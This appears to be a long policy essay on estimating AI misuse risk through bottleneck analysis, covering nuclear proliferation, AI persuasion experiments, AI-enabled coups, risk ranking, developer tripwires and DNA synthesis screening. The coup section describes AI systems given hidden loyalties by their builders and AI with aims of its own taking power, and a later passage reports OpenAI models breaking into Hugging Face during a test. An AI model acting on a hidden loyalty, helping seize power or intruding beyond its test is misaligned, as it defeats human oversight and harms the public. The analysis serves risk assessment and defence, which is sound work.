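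| Time for enabling technology to double | Detection falls behind after | Undetected programmes in ten years | If more states are tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.44 |

The third column depends almost entirely on the second, which is calculated from their settings. In the model, detection is nearly certain while the detectors are ahead but soon drops to about 10 percent once they fall behind. Each year behind therefore adds about 0.045 undetected programmes (0.05 × 0.9), so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed date when the two scores cross. Allison and Herzog acknowledge this and call the model a heuristic, not a forecast. It also counts undetected programmes, not finished weapons.

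The last column accounts for motive. With the fastest AI progress, the expected number more than triples if states respond to the opportunity. Large, early investments in detection would halve the risk in the middle row, from 0.26 to 0.13, if the number of attempts stayed the same. In the bottom row, they would reduce it only from 0.40 to 0.39. Allison and Herzog conclude that in such a world, controlling the enabling technology or giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons would do more good.

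Their figure of 5 percent a year for how often states start secret nuclear programmes is hard to check. They list four programmes uncovered since 1991, but two of those began earlier. The other two, over 34 years, give a rate of about 6 percent a year, which is close to their figure. But this count leaves out undetected programmes, which are the ones they are trying to model.

Allison and Herzog also discuss the scholar Montgomery's objection that states may struggle to absorb AI into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed proliferators who tried to use earlier technologies. They reply that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so a state will probably already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison shows that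 civilian skills can transfer quickly, but Ukraine was openly at war and could recruit anyone it liked. A secret programme can't recruit so freely, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of biological weapons suggests that secrecy itself makes organisations worse at learning.

### Influence operations

An influence operation has to produce messages, get them in front of people and change their minds. AI has helped most with producing the messages.

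Producing content was already cheap for large influence operations, but AI has made it cheaper. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes research by Wack and colleagues on a propaganda website that started using AI. The site then published more articles on more topics, and readers in the study found them as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. Wack had expected the larger volume to bring sloppier work. The study doesn't show that more people visited the site.

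#### Changing a reader's mind

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Each person had text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

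The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 12.9 points for the AI models.

In another experiment, AI and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between AI and the canvassers is better established, with an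 interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the human persuaders' bottleneck. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters did slightly but not significantly better afterwards. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly a debater's length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

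The debaters therefore seem to have lacked time more than rhetorical skill. AI could fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation at full speed but only 12 when slowed down, and conversations with more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at identifying the false ones. Nobody can speak 294 words in a second, so this result may not carry over to spoken conversation.

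When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

#### Reaching people who will listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people will spend that long discussing politics with a stranger.

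Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people see an advertisement and it persuades 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000 people. A chatbot persuades 5 percent of the people who talk to it, but only 20,000 do, so it persuades 1,000. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise that to 2,000, still far fewer than the advertisement persuades. To match the advertisement without improving the chatbot, the operator would need five times as many people, or 100,000, to talk to it.

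Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for the cost of getting people's attention. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. After adding that cost, they estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can expand its advertising much more easily than it can find more voters willing to chat, so they concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat on a large scale. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones would probably persuade voters more cheaply, but better arguments would not by themselves make more voters willing to chat.

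Several researchers think this constraint will last. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that studies pay too much attention to how a message affects each reader and too little to how many people see it. He is one of Hackenburg's co-authors, and the two findings are compatible. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that most people follow little political news and probably won't follow more, however much of it AI writes.

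Real campaigns have given this view some support. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models, and that its services did not appear to have meaningfully increased their audiences. That evidence is more than two years old and covers only operations that were caught, which used AI mainly to produce posts and articles. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, which is much closer to what worked in their experiments. Nobody has published a good measurement of how many people such operations reach or persuade.

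AI researchers are more worried than this record suggests. In a survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 79 percent of them were significantly or extremely concerned about AI being used to manipulate public opinion on a large scale. They may be right about the future, but knowing how to build AI models doesn't make them experts on how voters make up their minds.

#### Who already has an audience?

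Reach is a bottleneck for a new operation with no followers, but much less so for a government that controls the national media or a company whose chatbot hundreds of millions of people already use each week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. Nyhan and colleagues similarly expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from states that shape AI to favour their own version of events. They also expect AI to help operators with few resources, who may have been short of writers.

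Some influence operations don't need a large audience. A lobbyist might need to persuade only the 12 members of a committee, although they may trust a longtime colleague more than any stranger, human or AI. For mass campaigns, though, a high score on a persuasion test would be a poor trigger for safeguards unless the developer also considered who could use the model to reach a large audience.

### Seizures of power

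Someone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and technicians to keep things running. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize control of the Soviet Union. They commanded the army and the security services on paper, but key units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters had enough weapons and technical knowledge but too few people willing to use them.

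*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could change this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the people who might have refused orders, resigned or talked to a journalist.

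They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state or other leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law or the institution. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a loyalty that stayed hidden while the army or government came to depend on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons far faster than anyone who might stop them.

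Unlike the actors in most misuse assessments, those in these scenarios are presidents, generals and heads of AI companies, who already have authority or control over the systems. Safeguards that keep strangers from getting dangerous help from a chatbot don't work against someone who can order their removal.

An invented example shows how much the need for cooperation might matter. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If AI takes over the work of 15 of them, only five need to agree, and the chance rises to about 59 percent.

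But commanders don't usually decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning. In the extreme case where they all make the same choice, the plot has a 90 percent chance of success whether it needs 20 commanders or five, so AI adds nothing at this step. The argument is strongest where people would otherwise refuse as individuals, for reasons of conscience or law.

#### Objections

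AI can't replace the commanders until somebody gives it their jobs. CSIS notes that institutional barriers slow the adoption of AI in critical military systems, and that the US Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Automating police work and much of an army's work would also require large numbers of physical machines. These are good reasons to think that the need for human cooperation still limits would-be dictators today. They are less reassuring about the future, because an army might automate for ordinary military reasons, such as keeping up with a rival, and remove that limit without anybody planning a coup.

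A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter under *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a plotter could not easily use people to keep the systems under control while also using the systems to get around people. If the AI had aims of its own, he might hand power to it by mistake. This could deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the public would lose its protection whether he or the AI ended up in power. Hackers might also be able to take control of an automated army, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, so computer security could become one of the main obstacles to seizing power.

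*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more broadly that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent loss of control, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Courts, elections, strikes and rival parties have all removed or restrained powerful people. Davidson and his co-authors have a partial answer, because many of these checks also rely on people. A court needs police to enforce its rulings, and a strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' work. But a rival institution or foreign government could have capable AI of its own, and would not need the plotter's staff to resist him. Their argument is therefore much stronger if one group has a large lead in AI than if several have similar systems.

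Developers might also restore the check by training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson discusses this idea and its downsides in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Someone has to decide what the law requires, and a leader who controls the legislature can change it. Human soldiers also sometimes refuse orders that are legal but monstrous, which an AI trained only to refuse unlawful orders might not do. Even so, a rule that stopped AI from helping with openly illegal seizures of power would mean that plotters needed human help again.

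### Comparing the three cases

| | What holds most actors back | Whose position AI could change most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Material, facilities and state backing | States with advanced civilian programmes | Decades of history, but no measurement of AI's help |
| Influence operations | Reach and the audience's interest | Those who already have an audience | Large experiments on persuasion, little data on reach |
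| Seizures of power | Other people's cooperation | Leaders of governments, armies and AI companies | History of coups without AI, and argument |

Conclusions about AI's effect on nuclear weapons risk are most certain for small groups, because the barrier they face is physical and a better chatbot doesn't remove it. They are much less certain for states, since AI might affect both a state's ability to build a weapon and its ability to hide the work, and nobody has measured either effect.

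For influence operations, the experiments leave little doubt that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in a text conversation. Mass campaigns by outsiders are probably still limited by how many people they can reach, but the evidence from real operations predates the models that did so well in the experiments. A field study that counted how many people answered an AI campaigner, and how many of them changed their minds, would considerably reduce this uncertainty.

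AI-enabled seizures of power are the most speculative of the three risks. There is good historical reason to believe that people can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, but there is no case in which AI replaced enough of them for a coup to succeed. It is also hard to see how an experiment could test this safely. Analysts can still track how many decisions armies and governments hand to AI, and who has the authority to change its instructions. Those arrangements could remove the need for people's cooperation, which is the bottleneck here, even if the model's test scores don't improve.

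## Setting priorities from the analysis

The evidence on weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and coups comes in different units, from the share of novices who finish a laboratory task to the number of pence given to charity. A developer with one team of evaluators still has to decide which danger to study first, and expected harm gives it a common measure:

extra expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × change in chance of success × damage per success

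This is SaferAI's formula for cyberattacks, with the chance of success replaced by the amount AI changes that chance. In the three invented scenarios below, each actor makes one attempt a year, and damage is in arbitrary units.

| Scenario | Actors | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Damage per success | Relative uplift | Extra expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1 | 20 times | 1.9 |
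| Y | 10 | 10% | 30% | 5 | 3 times | 10 |
| Z | 100 | 0.02% | 0.03% | 5,000 | 1.5 times | 50 |

Ranking by relative uplift puts X first and Z last, while ranking by extra expected harm reverses the order. X is like a petty crime that many people attempt, and Z is like a mass-casualty attack that nearly always fails. AI adds only one success per 10,000 attempts at Z, but each success does 50,000 times as much damage as a success at X.

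Z was also the largest danger before AI. Its expected harm is 100 a year without AI and 150 with it, while Y goes from 5 to 15 and X from 0.1 to 2. Any measure that cut the chance of success at Z by a third would offset all the harm AI adds to Z, even if the measure had nothing to do with AI.

The formula assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. If AI also changes how many people try, or how much damage they do, the analyst should calculate the total harm with and without AI and take the difference. Suppose AI made Y so much easier that 30 more people tried it. Y's total would be 40 × 30% × 5 = 60, which is 55 more than without AI, so Y would rank above Z.

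### How firm is the order?

Z leads Y by a factor of five. Since the inputs multiply, overestimating any one of Z's inputs by more than a factor of five would put the two in the wrong order. Z would fall behind if it had 15 actors instead of 100, or if a success did damage of 800 instead of 5,000. For rare attacks, analysts are unlikely to know either figure that precisely.

The change in the chance of success is even harder to estimate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in Y, researchers would need about 60 people in each group of a trial. They would need about 390,000 per group for Z, the scenario that matters most, so no trial can measure it directly.

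An analyst can at least work out how sure she needs to be to rank Z above Y. Suppose she thinks AI gives Z's actors either the full gain or nothing. If she puts the chance of the full gain at 30 percent, Z's extra expected harm is 15 and Z stays ahead of Y. At 10 percent, the extra expected harm is 5 and Y comes first. The order changes at 20 percent. Two experts who disagree about Z can then argue about whether the chance is above or below 20 percent, which is more useful than arguing about whether Z is "serious".

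Forecasters also distinguish uplift from risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about the 153-person laboratory trial. Forecasters thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. That would follow if novices account for a quarter of the existing risk and nobody else benefits, because 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2. Forecasters may also have considered the stages that the trial left out.

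### Karnofsky's tripwires

Some dangers need years of preparation and others don't, so a developer can't plan from expected harm alone. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, tried to choose the ones that do. A "tripwire" is much like a capability threshold. If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if it doesn't. Karnofsky wants each tripwire to meet five conditions:

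1. A model with the capability, widely released without strong safeguards, would plausibly add to the risks that society already faces.
2. Reducing that risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without them, there is a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion.
4. The description of the capability is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
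5. AI might acquire the capability fairly soon.

Karnofsky favours dangers that are hard to reduce, because a developer can apply an easy remedy as soon as a risk looks at all plausible, whereas protecting a model from theft by a state takes long preparation. He would therefore leave a large danger with an easy remedy off his list, although somebody should still apply the remedy.

He also says that, in principle, the harm safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including the benefits lost when a developer delays or restricts a useful model. That comparison can change which safeguard a developer should buy first. Suppose one safeguard would remove 5 percent of Z's extra harm, preventing 2.5 units a year, and another at the same price would remove 80 percent of Y's, preventing 8. The developer should buy the safeguard for Y first, even though Z is the greater danger.

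Karnofsky pairs each candidate with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that a developer could in principle run within about a year.

| Candidate tripwire | Limit eval | Potential damage, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without AI | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 |
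| Raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological programme to the level of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best specialists | Possibly more than a natural pandemic |
| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber specialists attempt very difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to it | Hard to estimate |
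| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers work with AI and see whether they find many more flaws | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote | Hard to quantify |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Models do the work of AI researchers, and developers watch for faster progress | Speculative but extreme |

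He thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. He gives brief reasons for his damage figures but no published calculations, and he calls the whole proposal a sketch. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

A model that passes a limit eval might still be unable to cause the harm outside the test. But there is no harder test left that could show this, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume the model may well have the capability. Cheaper tests can only provide reassurance, by showing that a model fails at something it would need to do to pass the limit eval. In that case, the developer can reasonably skip the limit eval.

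Researchers have since run experiments that come close to some of these tests. The 153-person trial resembles the first test, though it covered only part of the work. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter, which is close to the measure Karnofsky proposed. By their estimate, chatbots at best roughly halve the cost of ordinary campaigning, which is hardly a dramatic improvement.

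Karnofsky's most useful suggestion for bottleneck analysis is to run the laboratory test with a human expert instead of an AI model, advising the novices from a distance as a future model might. If the novices still failed, good advice would not be enough for them to succeed, and a model's higher score on a knowledge test would be no reason for alarm. If they succeeded, developers would know what to expect from a model as good as the expert.

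### Why fraud dropped out

Karnofsky uses fraud to show how his damage condition shortens the list. AI could be very useful for large-scale fraud, but he expects early cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting fraud, partly with the same AI, before losses grew too large. This thermostatic effect works because fraud does its damage gradually.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-enabled fraud costs $1 billion a month until banks stop it with new defences. The total would be $6 billion if they need six months, which is below Karnofsky's lower bar, but $18 billion if they need 18 months, which is well above it. Defenders would have no such chance to adjust to a pandemic, because the first successful attack could do most of the damage.

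So fraud stops being a priority only if banks respond quickly. Meta seems less sure that they will. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of Meta's three cyber thresholds is widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams.

### What developers have done since

When Karnofsky wrote, three AI companies had published fairly detailed policies of this kind and sixteen had announced that they would. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum now has one that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the upper of its two cyber thresholds. The companies' biological thresholds have converged on help for non-experts, which was Karnofsky's first candidate. But the companies still have no shared definition of "significant" help, so two of them could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

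Anthropic moved away from firm commitments in February 2026, when it adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports two reasons. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

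According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky advocated the change and now thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead has recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review.

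The incentive that Anthropic described affects any company that ranks its own dangers. If ranking a scenario first commits the company to heavy costs, the company has a reason to make small optimistic adjustments to the inputs. In the example above, a fivefold adjustment to one input was enough to move Z out of first place. Outside reviewers can catch such adjustments only if they see the inputs as well as the conclusion.

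### Testing the limiting steps

The first use of a ranking is to decide what to test. In its guidance on cyber threat modelling, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to trace each scenario through an established list of attack stages, and to use workshops and tabletop exercises to find where AI help would matter most. It then suggests linking each scenario to particular evaluations. Writing down these links makes a team less likely to run a test mainly because it exists.

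The Forum also recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model does certain tasks significantly better than the other resources people have. For biology, it lists coming up with ideas, acquiring materials, helping with design and troubleshooting, release, and doing research autonomously. For cyberattacks, it lists planning, discovering unknown flaws, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target from start to finish.

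These lists cover most of each chain, so a developer can't tell from them which step limits a given actor. The cyber list also leaves out getting paid, which may now be the step that limits many criminals. A developer would do better to test the limiting step in each of the top few scenarios in its ranking.

AI's effect is also easier to measure on one step than on the whole project. Suppose Z's actors succeed 0.02 percent of the time because they pass the limiting step 2 percent of the time and everything else 1 percent of the time. If AI raises the pass rate on the limiting step to 3 percent, the whole project becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed, as in the table. A trial of that step would need about 3,800 people per group, compared with 390,000 for a trial of the whole project. That is still far more than anyone has recruited, so the developer would probably have to test the model alone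 on the step or find a harmless substitute that people pass more often.

A developer can start with inexpensive checks to decide what needs closer study. The Forum suggests using the computing power that went into a model as an initial signal, then comparing the model's scores with a reference model's to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. The developer can then reserve expensive trials for models that stand out and for steps where the result could change its decision.

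The Forum wants developers to keep updating their threat models as incidents come in. The ARTEX attacks, for example, are a reason to also test cheap models working together.

### Placing safeguards on the help that matters

A ranking can also show which kinds of help a developer should restrict. The Forum's examples are refusing specific requests about software vulnerabilities and watching more closely for certain kinds of output. Narrow safeguards like these interfere less with legitimate users. Suppose a model gets a million biology questions a month, 2 percent of them about the limiting step, and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless questions. Filtering every question would block about 10,000 harmless ones, compared with about 200 if the filter covered only questions about the limiting step.

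But a developer can make the safeguard too narrow. In the invented project with steps A to E, a general-purpose model that made each step up to 1.5 times as likely to succeed raised the project's chance of success from 2.5 to 11.3 percent. Blocking the model's help with C, the hardest step, would reduce that to 7.5 percent, still three times the chance without AI. Blocking its help with E instead would have the same effect, because the model increases the chance of success at both steps by the same proportion. Blocking its help with A would reduce the project's chance only to 10.1 percent.

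The developer should therefore start by safeguarding the step where AI makes the largest proportional difference, which won't always be the hardest step. If the model helps substantially with several steps, the safeguards have to cover more than one.

These measures apply only to the developer's own model. In cyber, open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Restricting the newest model may give defenders valuable time, but it won't keep attackers from getting similar help for long.

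### Protecting barriers that AI does not remove

Some barriers don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Karnofsky writes that "no AI risk is only about AI" and accepts that tight enough control of key materials and technologies might keep the danger from biological weapons low even if AI could give expert-level advice.

His example is DNA synthesis. Researchers routinely order DNA from companies that make it, and a better chatbot doesn't remove the need for this physical material. Screening means the company checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical.

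AI companies also support compulsory screening of DNA orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a June 2026 open letter in which Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and many others asked the United States to require it. AI companies have an interest in this solution, since DNA companies bear most of the cost and screening hardly slows AI development, but that doesn't make it a bad one.

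According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a US government policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST will test the suppliers' screening, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend such rules to the whole market, and both chambers have bipartisan bills.

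Rules in one large market can reach suppliers elsewhere. US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think screening requirements for everyone who sells to US buyers could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The European Union is also considering a screening mandate, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. China has about 34 percent of the world's providers, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington and Beijing should discuss screening in their AI talks because neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

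A barrier like this needs upkeep and clear targets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still buy cheaply and easily. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* identifies cost as a major obstacle to wider screening, so AI could strengthen this barrier if it can make customer checks cheaper.

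### Guarding the weakening step or strengthening another

When AI makes one step easier, defenders can try to make that step harder again or make a different step harder. Suppose AI raises the chance of passing C from 10 to 30 percent, so that the invented project's chance of success rises from 2.5 to 7.6 percent. Defenders could halve the project's chance with model safeguards that cut the chance of passing C to 15 percent, or with a physical control that cuts the chance of passing E from 50 to 25 percent.

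| Defence | Actor using today's AI | Actor using later AI that makes C certain, without safeguards | Actor without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| Guard C | 3.8% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| Strengthen E | 3.8% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Both | 1.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |

Strengthening E still halves the risk when the safeguards at C have failed, and it works against people who never use AI. The first column doesn't show these advantages, so the two defences look equal there. Strengthening E is the better choice if every route to the harm passes through E and legitimate users can bear the burden. If the actor can bypass E, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

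Guarding C also has advantages, because a developer can usually change its safeguards faster than a government can pass a law, and the same safeguards may protect against several other projects that need similar help. These safeguards make sense as a first response while slower measures are developed.

The calculation also assumes that the chances of completing each step multiply. This does not hold for a criminal business whose output is limited by the step with the smallest capacity. Making a step harder reduces that business's output only if the step becomes the new limit, so defenders who expect AI to remove one limit should work on the step that would limit the business next.

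The best available forecasts support using both kinds of defence against biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3 percent, which rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA companies to screen orders and customers.

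Together, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The 0.4 percent figure combines the effects of screening and the model safeguards, and all three numbers are judgements about something that has never happened on that scale.

The same experts underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Screening laws take years to pass and put into effect, so governments that wait until AI has clearly weakened the other barriers will probably start too late.

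## How the analysis goes wrong

An analyst who estimates an actor's chance of success at 0.02 percent has usually multiplied several guesses, and multiplying enough of them can make almost any project look impossible. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50 percent for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2 percent, but he won the nomination the following year.

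### Too many steps, or too few

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. jefftk (2016) quotes and disputes his explanation in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. In Yudkowsky's view, people go wrong mainly on the later steps, where each estimate should assume that the actor has already passed every earlier one. A group that has passed four hard steps is probably more capable than the analyst thought, so she should raise her estimate for the fifth. People rarely raise it enough, because imagining a surprising success affects them less than seeing one. He adds that they overlook other routes to the same outcome and tend to give any step a middling probability, so listing more steps lowers the overall estimate.

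An analyst who gives every step about a 70 percent chance of success will estimate the same project's overall chance at 24 percent if she divides it into four steps, 6 percent with eight steps, and 0.3 percent with sixteen. She can catch the error by splitting one step in two and checking whether the total changes. Each half of a 70 percent step should get about 84 percent.

Leaving out a step has the opposite effect. If actors pass the missing step one time in ten, the estimate is ten times too high. Mauroni says people who warn of AI-assisted bioterrorism make this mistake. He takes five requirements from a 2005 study by Milton Leitenberg and grants that AI could help with the middle three. He complains that they always seem to skip the first and last, obtaining the right pathogen and dispersing it.

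The analyst can roughly check for both errors by removing AI from her model and comparing its predictions with the historical record. If the model predicts a successful attack every two years but none has occurred in 30 years, she has probably left out an obstacle or counted too many attackers. If it predicts one every 10,000 years but three have occurred in the past 50, she has probably listed too many steps or missed a route.

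Statements of intent are a poor substitute for this check. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recalls that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. No such attack followed, so something other than a lack of religious approval must have prevented it.

jefftk defends multiplying steps. He had used it to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had singled out the result as an egregious case of the fallacy. jefftk replies that he did make each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses estimate in the same way how many people will go from seeing an offer to buying something, and he says they do much better than with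 a single overall guess. That is a fair point, but a business can compare its estimates with its sales every week. Nobody gets such feedback about biological attacks.

The fallacy also distorts the search for bottlenecks less than it distorts estimates of total danger. If AI doubles every actor's chance of passing one step, it doubles the chance of finishing, even if the analyst has badly misjudged the other steps.

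### Actors who change their plans

Attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) concluded that event trees, which branch into the possible outcomes of each stage, are not enough on their own to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that terrorists can research their options before choosing.

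Suppose an attacker has two routes, and on any given day one is open and the other is closed. An analyst who doesn't know which is open gives each a 50 percent chance of being open, but an attacker who researches the routes first will succeed every time. Asking intelligence analysts to allow for what the attacker knows doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Brown and Cox think this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

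An actor can also settle for an easier goal. Mauroni asks why a disturbed loner would attempt a biological weapon when he could get a gun. A group with money can hire the skill it lacks, so its bottleneck becomes money or trust. Or an actor can redesign the project around what AI does well, which is the hardest change to foresee. Suppose a criminal group closely studies 20 targets a year and succeeds against six, or 30 percent. AI doesn't help the group study targets, so an analyst who tests that step reports no uplift. But with AI, each attempt takes so little effort that the group stops studying targets and tries 2,000 of them. It succeeds against 1 percent, or 20.

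A list of scenarios built from past cases will miss changes like this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection leans towards attacks that have been common before. Experts had suggested stranger combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm (a program that spreads by itself). They replied that novel scenarios would probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any human attacker. The incident fell outside all nine of their scenarios, though one incident doesn't show that they misjudged the size of the risk.

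Engineers add a "leak" term to a model to cover the chance of success by a route the model doesn't list. Murray and colleagues call this term important but set it to zero for simplicity. That choice matters most when the modelled chance is small. If the listed routes give a 0.1 percent chance and the unlisted ones add 0.2 percentage points, the true chance is three times the estimate.

Evaluators can look for unlisted routes by giving a team only the goal and letting it choose how to reach it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such a search is reassuring only if the evaluators are better than real attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match states. Evaluators have an advantage when they can use a version of the model without safeguards, but they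 lose that advantage if the weights leak or the developer releases them.

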